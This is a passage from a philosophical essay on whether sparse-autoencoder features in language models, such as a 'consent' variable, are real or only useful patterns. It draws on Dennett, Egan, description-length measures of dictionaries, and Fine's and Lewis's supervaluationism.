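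Dennett extends this to Jones's and Brown's rival accounts of what a woman called Ella believes and wants. Both accounts predict most of what she does, but they disagree on some important cases, where sometimes one is right and sometimes the other. Dennett holds that if nobody can find any order in these successes that would improve either account, both patterns are real and no deeper fact determines which beliefs are really Ella's. Davidson had compared rival interpretations to the Fahrenheit and Celsius scales, which give different numbers for the same temperature. Dennett thinks this comparison understates the disagreement, because Jones and Brown expect Ella to do different things. The expressed and valid variables also differ in more than scale, since only the expressed variable is high for a patient who signs under threat.

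The argument applies only partly to language models. Dennett accepts that examining the physical details closely enough would predict Ella better than either account, but this usually takes too much work. A researcher can predict a model's response to any one text by running the model, and can trace why two candidate variables disagree, so few candidates will remain tied. Researchers still have to trade off a simple description with many errors against a complicated one with few, because nobody can understand a model by listing every multiplication it performs.

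### Measuring a dictionary in bits

An SAE can also serve as a code for sending activations. The sender names the active latents and says how active each one is, and the receiver uses the dictionary to rebuild the activation. Suppose two dictionaries give equally good reconstructions. One has 1,024 latents, with four active on each token, and the other has 65,536, with two active. Naming a latent takes 10 bits in the small dictionary and 16 in the large one, so naming all the active latents takes 40 bits per token with the small dictionary and 32 with the large one.

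But the sender also has to transmit the dictionary, and the large one has 64 times as many directions. If each direction is 768 numbers of 8 bits, the extra directions take about 396 million bits. At a saving of 8 bits per token, the large dictionary makes up for them after about 50 million tokens. That point would come sooner if the sender also transmitted the levels of activity, because the large dictionary has fewer to send. Therefore, even for the same model, the small dictionary gives a shorter description of a million tokens, but the large one gives a shorter description of a billion.

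Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey (2024), in *Interpretability as Compression*, proposed judging SAEs by description length: among those that meet a set standard of accuracy, prefer the one that gives the shortest description. Leaving out the dictionary, they estimate the bits per token as at most about

*L*(*B* + log₂ *D*),

where *L* is the number of active latents, *B* the bits needed for each level of activity, and *D* the dictionary size. A published SAE for GPT-2, with 65 of its 25,000 latents active and 7 bits for each level, needs 1,405 bits. Sending the activation's 768 numbers directly at the same precision takes 5,376. At the other extreme is a dictionary with one latent for every possible text of 128 tokens. The paper puts this at 13,993 bits, but that figure multiplies two terms that the formula adds, and the formula gives about 2,006. The ordinary SAE still comes out shortest, though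 it has the advantage of losing 7% of the variance.

The researchers also compared SAEs with equal error on images of handwritten digits. In narrow dictionaries, the latents were small fragments of digits, and in very wide ones they looked like whole digits. A dictionary of intermediate width gave the shortest description, and its latents resembled pen strokes that several digits share.

Unlike sparsity, description length doesn't always favour splitting. Ayonrinde and colleagues show that giving a combination of two features its own latent shortens the description only if the features occur together often enough. They also point out that a code can exploit hierarchy by specifying a narrow latent only when the corresponding broad one is active.

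This changes which dictionary is preferable in the earlier consent example, where half of all texts contain no consent and the rest divide evenly among plain consent, medical consent and consent to data use. Reporting whether a latent is active takes an average of one bit per text if the latent is active on half of the texts, and 0.65 bits if it is active on a sixth.

| What the code reports | Separate dictionary | Merged dictionary |
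|---|---|---|
| Every latent, on every text | 2.30 bits | 1.95 bits |
| The medical and data latents only when the consent latent is active | 1.92 bits | – |

The merged dictionary has no latent for consent in general, so it can't use the second code. Both dictionaries have three directions, so sending the directions adds the same length to each description. The general consent latent makes the description longer under the first code, but under the second it makes the description slightly shorter than any the merged dictionary achieves.

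Later papers score dictionaries by other measures. *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025) uses the latents' total activity, which favours the merged dictionary, as in the original example. *The Rate-Distortion-Polysemanticity Tradeoff in SAEs* (2026) uses the number of active latents and leaves out the dictionary itself, treating it as shared infrastructure. By that measure, the dictionary of 65,536 latents scores better than the one of 1,024, however little text there is.

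Which dictionary gives the shortest description depends on what one agrees to count, which should discourage a realist who hoped that brevity would single out the right one. A deflationist can accept this, but she needs more than brevity too, because a compressed computer file is short and explains nothing to a reader. Ayonrinde and colleagues therefore add a second requirement, that people can understand each latent separately and get the meaning of a combination by adding up the parts.

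### Choosing a dictionary by task

If no dictionary is the correct one, feature splitting is not a sign of error. Williams and colleagues argue that researchers treat it as a problem because they assume a network has one true decomposition. They recommend explanatory pluralism, the view that science often needs several models of the same thing, each suited to a different aim. On this view, researchers should judge a decomposition by how well it helps them understand causes, predict behaviour and intervene.

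If features are useful patterns, Leask and colleagues' advice to pick the dictionary size that suits the task is reasonable, and so is the similar pragmatism of *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*. A hospital looking for every record that mentions consent might choose a small dictionary with one broad latent, while a lawyer studying how a model treats cookie banners might need a large dictionary.

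A realist can also choose dictionaries by task, however. A dictionary can be useful for a task and still describe the model poorly, so the success of this approach doesn't show that no dictionary is correct independently of any task. Deflationists make that further claim. The instability of current SAEs is weak evidence for it, because imperfect tools would give different results even if there were one correct dictionary.

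### Real structures with an optional label

The philosopher Frances Egan is a realist about internal structures and a deflationist about what they represent. *A Deflationary Account of Mental Representation* illustrates this position with an adding machine. One mapping groups the machine's physical states into symbols, and a second assigns numbers to the symbols. Egan calls these numbers mathematical content. When the machine is in the states for 2 and 3, it goes into the state for 5. The states and the causal relations between them are real, and a theory on which the machine computes addition describes how they are organised.

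Saying that an internal state represents a fly or an edge goes further. Egan calls this cognitive content and treats it as a gloss, an informal description that connects the theory to what people wanted explained. She thinks the right gloss for a frog that snaps at both flies and small dark pellets depends on the question. A scientist studying the frog's place in its environment can say the state represents flies, and one studying how its eyes work can say it represents small dark moving things.

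A language model might compute ReLU(*p* · *h*), which is positive whenever a text's activation vector *h* has a positive component along the direction *p*. On Egan's account, that computation and its effects on later layers are facts about the model, while the label "consent" is a gloss on them. She limits which glosses are allowed. States can represent the Dow Jones index, for example, only if they track the market, which requires a causal connection, barring a miracle. But in her précis of *Deflating Mental Representation* (2025), Egan argues that a state is accurate or mistaken only relative to a gloss. If the computed value is high when a patient signs under threat, it is wrong under the gloss "valid consent" and right under "expressed consent".

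In *Is the free-energy principle a formal theory of semantics?*, Ramstead, Friston and Hipólito (2020) list both Dennett and Egan among those who treat representations as useful fictions. Egan rejects that description because fictions can't cause anything, whereas the structures in her theory can and do. She also distinguishes her view from Dennett's, arguing that these structures have their causal roles whether or not anybody interprets them.

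Dennett and Egan could differ on the earlier case of a model that handles consent through hundreds of separate mechanisms. Dennett could still say that the model tracks consent. *You Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!* (2026) likewise treats grammar as real even if no circuit in a network corresponds to it. Egan's gloss has to apply to an internal structure, so she could not call anything the consent variable unless the mechanisms worked together as one.

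Mace and Roskies, in *Vehicle realism, content pragmatism*, object that content guides how researchers pick out such structures. Neuroscientists look for signals that vary with something they already care about, such as the onset of a cue, and then revise what they count as the signal, perhaps moving from single cells to a whole population. Mace and Roskies therefore doubt that anyone can be a realist about structure and a pragmatist about content. Shagrir, in *On Egan's Conception of Computation*, notes the similar threat that if content helps to identify a computation, the computation is partly a gloss too.

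Researchers who train a probe on passages labelled for consent are in the position that Mace and Roskies describe. Egan replied to a reader with a similar objection that scientists do start from something they describe in terms of content, but that the resulting explanation need not mention that content. This reply works for a single direction, because its effects on the output don't depend on why someone looked for it. It works less well for dictionaries, because the separate and merged dictionaries divide the same activation differently. Unless later layers favour one division, a researcher who chooses *p* because it matches "consent" has used the gloss to pick the structure.

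### Whether anything counts as a feature

A variable that is high on an arbitrary 500 of 1,000 passages usually doesn't count as a useful pattern, because no description of those passages is much shorter than a list marking each of the 1,000. Dennett answers a similar worry in a footnote, that someone could describe a frame very briefly by calling it F. A general system needs a name for each of the 2⁹⁰⁰ possible frames, so the names end up as long as the dot-by-dot descriptions.

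Others have tried to make the test stricter. Millhouse (2021) proposes that a system has a pattern to the extent that a short program can faithfully interpret the system as having it. A program that reads consent off one direction is shorter than one with a new instruction for every passage. Martínez and a co-author base their criterion on conditional Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces one thing when given another.

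These replies exclude arbitrary lists but still admit many other candidates. "Consent or cooking" takes only a few more words to define than "consent", and knowing that a text is about one or the other helps a little to predict the next word. It is therefore a real pattern by Dennett's test. The deflationist can call it a poor one, because it adds nothing for someone who already has separate variables for consent and cooking. Being a feature then becomes a matter of degree, and the researcher decides how good a pattern must be to count as one.

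A researcher who finds a short description of the activations still needs to compare them with those of a random network, to check that the pattern doesn't come only from the text.

### Whether the claim could be false

A more serious worry is that the claim "the model acts on consent" could never be false, since someone could always find a purpose for which it is close enough to true. Suppose a hospital's model handles 1,000 requests for medical records. The patient never agreed in 500 cases, agreed freely in 450, and signed under threat in 50. The model releases the record whenever the patient has signed.

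Valid consent correctly predicts 950 of these decisions. The claim that the model acts on valid consent passes if the hospital accepts errors on 5% of requests, but fails if it accepts only 3%. The claim can therefore be false once the hospital has fixed its purpose and tolerance. Anyone who raises the tolerance after seeing the results has replaced the claim with a weaker one. Dennett likewise insists that some interpretations are just wrong, such as one whose defender has to add that Ella mistook the bullets in a gun for foil-wrapped chocolates.

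A further check is to compare the pattern with its rivals. Expressed consent predicts all 1,000 decisions. If it is no harder to read from the model, greater simplicity cannot justify accepting the 50 errors, and the hospital should say that the model acts on signatures.

The reply only partly succeeds, because the deflationary view doesn't specify which cases the hospital should include. If the 1,000 cases included five threatened patients instead of 50, valid consent would predict 99.5% of the decisions and pass the stricter test too. Choosing the test in advance keeps people from adjusting it to fit the result, but they can still choose a bad test.

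### Whether the model follows a rule

The hospital may also want to know whether its model follows the rule "respect people's consent". It can't find this out from a correlate that is only good enough for some other purpose, because a 5% tolerance allows errors on all 50 threatened patients. The deflationist can reply that checking the rule is also a purpose, and a demanding one that requires the hospital to look at threatened patients separately. The model released every record in that group, so the hospital can report 50 breaches without deciding which variable is the correlate of "consent".

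But the deflationist can say less about the difference between breaking one rule by mistake and following another correctly. In another footnote, Dennett imagines two people who agree exactly on what a machine will do but disagree about which program it is running, and so about which of its outputs are errors. Dennett thinks there is no answer to which program it is really running. Egan's account has a similar consequence, because mistakes exist only relative to a gloss. The hospital can say that the model broke the rule, but without choosing an interpretation it can't say whether the model misapplied the notion of valid consent or correctly applied the notion of a signature. Some realists hope to settle this by appealing to the function that a variable acquired in training.

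The reply also assumes that the hospital knows what its rule means. Egan notes that theorists borrow the categories of public language when they assign content, which causes little trouble for "fly". But the public category of "consent" doesn't settle whether an employee consents when she agrees because the request came from her boss. Two auditors with the same purpose and the same tolerance can classify this case differently and so match the word with different variables. To resolve the disagreement, they would need an account of what "consent" means, which their shared purpose does not provide.

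## Supervaluationism: truth on every acceptable match

Two auditors can disagree about the employee and her boss even though both understand the word "consent". A supervaluationist would expect this, because the theory holds that a vague word has several acceptable precise versions and nothing selects one of them. A sentence is true if it is true on every version, false if it is false on every version, and otherwise indeterminate. Fine worked this out for words like "bald" and "red" in *Vagueness, Truth and Logic* (1975), where he calls truth on every version super-truth. He has since proposed a different approach to vagueness. Nobody seems to have published an application of supervaluationism to features of neural networks, so extending it to a model's variables is a reconstruction.

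### Three variables and four cases

Suppose a model has three candidate variables for "consent". A and B are the earlier variables for expressed agreement and valid (free and informed) agreement, respectively. C is high when somebody agrees and nobody has threatened them. Pairing the word with each variable gives three matches. Assume for now that all three are admissible, meaning that each is consistent with everything that fixes the word's meaning.

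| Passage | A | B | C | "The consent variable is high" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A patient signs a form after the surgeon explains the operation | Yes | Yes | Yes | True |
| Surgeons operate on an unconscious patient | No | No | No | False |
| A visitor accepts a cookie banner without reading it | Yes | No | Yes | Indeterminate |
| An employee agrees because her boss threatens to dismiss her | Yes | No | No | Indeterminate |

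Although the last two cases are both indeterminate, a sentence that connects them can be true. One example is "if agreement under threat counts, the cookie click counts". On A, both count, so the conditional is true. On B and C, agreement under threat doesn't count, so the "if" part is false and the conditional is true by the usual rules of logic. It is therefore true on every match. The reverse, "if the cookie click counts, agreement under threat counts", is true on A but false on C, so it is indeterminate.

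The same reasoning works for totals. Suppose a model forwards 200 staff photographs under a rule that requires consent. In 150 cases the employee had agreed freely and with understanding, in 30 she had clicked without reading, and in 20 she had agreed under threat of dismissal. The model broke the rule 0 times on A, 20 times on C and 50 times on B. None of these is the true number of breaches, but it is true that there were at most 50 and that the model had consent for at least 150 photographs. A deflationist would give each auditor a figure to suit her purpose, whereas a supervaluationist would give both the same range.

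### Other ways to combine the verdicts

The two conditionals show that we can't treat "indeterminate" as a third truth value and calculate the value of a complex sentence from the values of its parts, as a simpler theory would. Both conditionals join the same two indeterminate sentences, but one is true and the other is indeterminate. Fine's example is a blob on the border between pink and red. "The blob is pink and red" is false, because nothing can be both, but "the blob is pink and the blob is pink" is as indeterminate as "the blob is pink".

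Fine calls such logical ties between borderline sentences penumbral connections. They can also link different words. If "consent" were matched to A and "permission" to B, the threatened employee would have consented to something without permitting it. An admissible match therefore has to fit related words at the same time.

Degrees of truth have a similar problem. According to *Vagueness in Predicates and Objects* (2023), fuzzy logic is the dominant approach among computer scientists. It lets a sentence have any truth value from 0 to 1. Suppose "the employee consented" has the value 0.4. In the usual version, its negation has the value 0.6, and two sentences joined by "and" take the lower of their values. "The employee consented and the employee did not consent" then has the value 0.4, although it is a contradiction and false on every match.

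Degrees can show that one borderline case is closer to consent than another, which super-truth leaves out. But Fine doubts that degrees make sense for words with several dimensions, such as "chair" and "game". "Consent" has this problem too. The cookie click falls short on information, the threatened agreement falls short on freedom, and no obvious scale compares the two.

One could instead use the share of matches on which a sentence is true. The cookie click would then score two thirds, the threatened agreement one third and the contradiction, correctly, zero. But duplicates change these shares, though not whether a sentence is true on every match. If the model had five near-identical copies of A, the threatened agreement would be true on five of seven matches.

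Super-truth is a unanimity rule. List, Egré and Dietrich (2026), in *Supervaluationism about vagueness and indeterminacy*, treat it as one of several ways to aggregate the verdicts of different precise versions. Another is subvaluationism, on which a sentence is true if at least one version makes it true. If the versions disagree about whether an employee consented, "the employee consented" and "the employee did not consent" are both true, but joining them with "and" gives a sentence that is true on no version. Subvaluationism therefore avoids indeterminate verdicts, but it has the serious drawback that two true sentences can't always be combined into one true sentence.

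### Vague words and surplus variables

The indeterminacy can come from the word. Fine illustrates this with an invented word, "nice", which applies to numbers above 15 and does not apply to numbers below 13, leaving 13, 14 and 15 unsettled. He distinguishes this vagueness from ambiguity, where a word has more than one full definition. Many words are both vague and ambiguous. *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (2026) gives the example of "harmful", which can refer to physical, emotional or reputational harm and is still vague when it refers only to emotional harm. "Consent" is similar, since its conditions differ between hospitals and contracts, and each kind of consent has borderline cases.

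But several variables may fit the word even when its meaning is clear enough. Suppose a developer defines consent as free and informed agreement and gives exact tests for "free" and "informed", so that whether the employee consented has a definite answer. The model might still have two variables that each match the definition on 99% of passages but fail on different ones. Where they disagree, "she consented" is true or false, but "the model's consent variable is high" is indeterminate. A better definition of "consent" wouldn't settle which variable corresponds to the word.

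Hartry Field discussed a similar case from physics, the word "mass" as Newtonians used it, in *Theory change and the indeterminacy of reference* (1973). The word could refer to either of two quantities in relativity theory. Rest mass doesn't depend on a body's speed, while relativistic mass grows with speed and is 1.25 times the rest mass at 60% of the speed of light. Newtonians believed that a body's mass doesn't change with its speed, which is true only of rest mass. They also believed that momentum is mass times velocity, which is strictly true only of relativistic mass. At the speeds they could study, the two quantities were practically equal.

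According to the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Field held that the Newtonians' word "mass" partially referred to both quantities. "A cannonball has more mass than a musket ball" is then true, because it is true whichever quantity "mass" is taken to mean. The problem arose because the Newtonians expected one quantity where there were two, not because they were careless with their definitions. A researcher who defined consent exactly but found two nearly equal variables for it in a model would be in much the same position.

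### One cat or 1,001

With enough nearly equal candidates, this becomes what philosophers call the problem of the many, after Unger's 1980 paper of that name. A cloud is a swarm of droplets that thins out towards the edge. Many slightly different collections of droplets qualify equally well as the cloud, so there seem to be either many clouds or none. Unger concluded that there are no clouds, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Problem of the Many*. Others have accepted that there are millions.

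Something similar could easily happen inside a model. Suppose it computes its reading for consent by adding up the contributions of several thousand neurons, and the weakest thousand hardly affect the total. Leaving out any one of those thousand gives a slightly different variable that is almost as good a candidate for the counterpart of "consent".

Lewis, in *Many, but almost one* (first published in 1993), discusses a cat called Tibbles who is shedding 1,000 loose hairs. Tibbles with all the hairs is one candidate for the cat, and leaving out any one hair gives another, so there are at least 1,001 candidates. Lewis thinks people never decided which of these the word "cat" applies to, and were sensible not to. Every acceptable interpretation selects exactly one candidate, so "there is exactly one cat on the mat" is true, even though "this one is the cat" isn't true of any candidate.

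Supervaluationism gives no independent support to the claim that the model has exactly one consent variable. The claim would be true on every acceptable match only because each match, by definition, pairs the word "consent" with a single variable. If we also allow matches that pair it with several variables or with none, the claim becomes indeterminate. The argument about cats has the same feature, and the Stanford Encyclopedia discusses the objection that supervaluationists simply assume there is one cloud. One reply is that the existence of exactly one cloud is more certain than anything a critic could use to argue against it, but nobody has that kind of certainty about variables in a language model.

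Lewis's second solution is to accept that there are many cats but count them as one, because they are almost identical. That would suit the variables that differ by one weak neuron, but not A, B and C, which give different answers about every employee who agrees under threat.

Lewis also thinks the rule about truth on every interpretation is more natural when the interpretations don't differ much. If a famous architect designed Fred's house, that is true whether or not "house" includes the attached garage. If a woman says she went "to the bank" and her bank stands beside a river, her sentence is true on both meanings, but it would be odd to call it true for that reason, since she presumably meant one or the other. A, B and C are more like the house with and without its garage. The consent of a patient and "the consent of the governed" differ more, and a researcher should use the context to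 choose between them before comparing matches.

### Which matches are admissible

The verdicts depend on which matches one admits. On the Stanford Encyclopedia's definition, a precise version of a language is admissible if it keeps every determinately true sentence true and every determinately false one false. But supervaluationists also define determinate truth as truth on every admissible version, so each definition depends on the other and neither can be applied on its own. Fine officially treats admissibility as basic. In practice, we have to decide which versions are admissible using cases that speakers agree on and connections such as the one between consent and permission.

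Whether A passes is debatable. Most speakers would say that a patient who signs at gunpoint has not consented, which counts against A. But people also say that someone "consented under duress", which suggests that agreement under threat is a defective kind of consent. There might be a fourth candidate, D, which is high whenever someone knowingly agrees, with or without a threat. If the employee knew what she was agreeing to, D is high for her and low for the cookie click.

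| Admissible matches | Signed form | Unconscious patient | Cookie click | Agreement under threat | "If the threat case counts, the click counts" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B and C | True | False | Indeterminate | Indeterminate | True |
| B and C | True | False | Indeterminate | False | True |
| A, B, C and D | True | False | Indeterminate | Indeterminate | Indeterminate |

Adding a match can unsettle sentences but never settle any, and removing one can only do the reverse. A researcher who stops looking after finding three variables may therefore report a connection as true on every match when it is false on a fourth they haven't found.

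Every match may also have to meet conditions on the variable itself, which could include the grounds on which realists rank candidates, such as a variable's effect on decisions. But researchers disagree about these conditions. *Getting Monosemantic About Monosemanticity* lists several criteria that researchers use to decide whether a unit has a single meaning, including that it reliably detects one concept and that it plays a single causal role. The paper argues that the same unit can pass one criterion and fail another. In the earlier example of a model that answers questions using B but forwards photographs using A, one researcher may admit only B and another only A.

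"Admissible" therefore seems to be vague as well. Lewis accepts this and says that the range of interpretations depends on context and is itself somewhat indeterminate. The first two rows of the table give different verdicts on the threatened employee, so if it is unsettled whether A is admissible, it is indeterminate whether her case is indeterminate. Fine allows for such higher orders of vagueness by considering different ways of drawing the set of admissible versions, then different ways of drawing the set of those ways, and so on. A sentence is then safe to assert only if it is true on all of them. The table's verdicts on the signed form and the unconscious patient hold under this stricter test.

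Fine shows that classical logic still holds even if admissibility is vague, because a logical truth is true on every precise version, whichever versions one admits. This vagueness is a problem only for anyone who wants a sharp line between settled and unsettled cases.

### Truth without a true part

"A is the correlate, or B is, or C is" is true on every match. But each of its parts is false on two of the three matches, so none of them is true. Critics object that an "or" sentence can't be true unless at least one of its parts is.

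Fine replies that the objection confuses two kinds of truth. On any single match, "or" works in the ordinary way and one part of the sentence is true. The sentence is super-true if it is true on every match, even if the part that is true differs between matches. He compares this with "John went to the bank or he did not", said of a man who went fishing. The sentence is true on both meanings of "bank", although neither half is true on both. Lewis answers the objection with an old puzzle, in which I can owe you a horse although there is no particular horse that I owe you.

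These replies deal with the logic, but a researcher who wants to steer a model still has to choose a particular direction, just as someone who owes a horse has to hand over a particular animal. She could steer with each candidate separately. If raising A, B and C each made the model more likely to forward a photograph, the claim that raising the consent variable has this effect would be true. If only two of them did, the claim would be indeterminate, and she would do better to report the three results.

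The objection seems stronger when the cases form a series. Suppose the pressure on an employee is scored from 0 to 100, and every admissible match has a cutoff between 40 and 60 at which agreement stops counting as consent. The sentence "There is a score at which one more point of pressure removes consent" is then true, although it is not true of any particular score. Fine accepts the corresponding claim about baldness, that for some number of hairs, losing one makes a person bald. He argues that this claim sounds wrong because people expect the number to be the same on every way of making "bald" precise.

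### Reasoning with "definitely"

Supervaluationists can keep every classically valid argument as long as the language has no word for "definitely". Once it has one, some familiar ways of reasoning fail, including the step from a valid argument to the corresponding "if ... then" sentence. "The visitor definitely consented" follows from "the visitor consented", because if the second is true on every match, so is the first. But "if the visitor consented, she definitely consented" is false on A and C, where she consented without definitely consenting.

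Arguing by cases fails for the same reason. Either the visitor consented or she didn't. If she did, it follows that she definitely did, and if she didn't, it follows that she definitely didn't. So there is a definite answer. Every step looks acceptable, but the conclusion contradicts the verdict that her case is indeterminate.

The supervaluationist can reply that these rules fail only in arguments about what is definite, and that keeping them would make borderline cases impossible. This is a fair defence for everyday uses of "consent", but it is weaker in a debate about whether a model has a definite correlate, because almost every step in that debate requires the word "definitely".

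Lewis considers another objection, which he credits to remarks by Saul Kripke. The approach starts from the premise that A, B and C have an equal claim to be the correlate. But on each match one variable is the correlate and the others are not, so "they have an equal claim" is false on every match. Neil McKinnon raises a related objection about mountains, which also applies to variables. There should be a reason why one thing is a mountain and a slightly different pile of rock isn't, yet on each precise version of "mountain" the choice is arbitrary.

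Lewis answers that the rule is only a presumption, which people suspend when it would make nonsense of what somebody is trying to say. Conversation does work that way, but the theory is incomplete because somebody has to judge when to suspend the rule. The claim that nothing favours one candidate over the others is one of the sentences that require suspending it.

### If the answer exists but nobody can know it

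An epistemicist avoids these difficulties by holding that exactly one candidate is right and nobody can find out which. Timothy Williamson, the best-known defender of this view, set it out in 1994. If he is right, one part of "A or B or C is the correlate" is true, classical rules apply without exception, and there is a particular score at which pressure rules out consent.

It is hard to say what makes one candidate right. Unger argued that if only one collection of droplets were the cloud, some principle would have to select it, and no such principle seems to exist. The epistemicist answers that something does select it, probably the way people use the word, but in a way too complicated for anyone to trace. If the critical score is 47, it might have been 48 had people used the word slightly differently. Many people doubt that usage is that precise. McKinnon (2002), in *Supervaluations and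 the problem of the many*, argues that his case against the supervaluationist solution also counts against the epistemicist one.

An epistemicist and a realist agree that there is a right answer, but the realist hopes to identify it from the model's training or behaviour. The epistemicist thinks even complete knowledge of the model might not reveal it, because nobody can know exactly where the meaning of "consent" ends. A supervaluationist would expect the same experimental results but denies that the meaning has an exact boundary.
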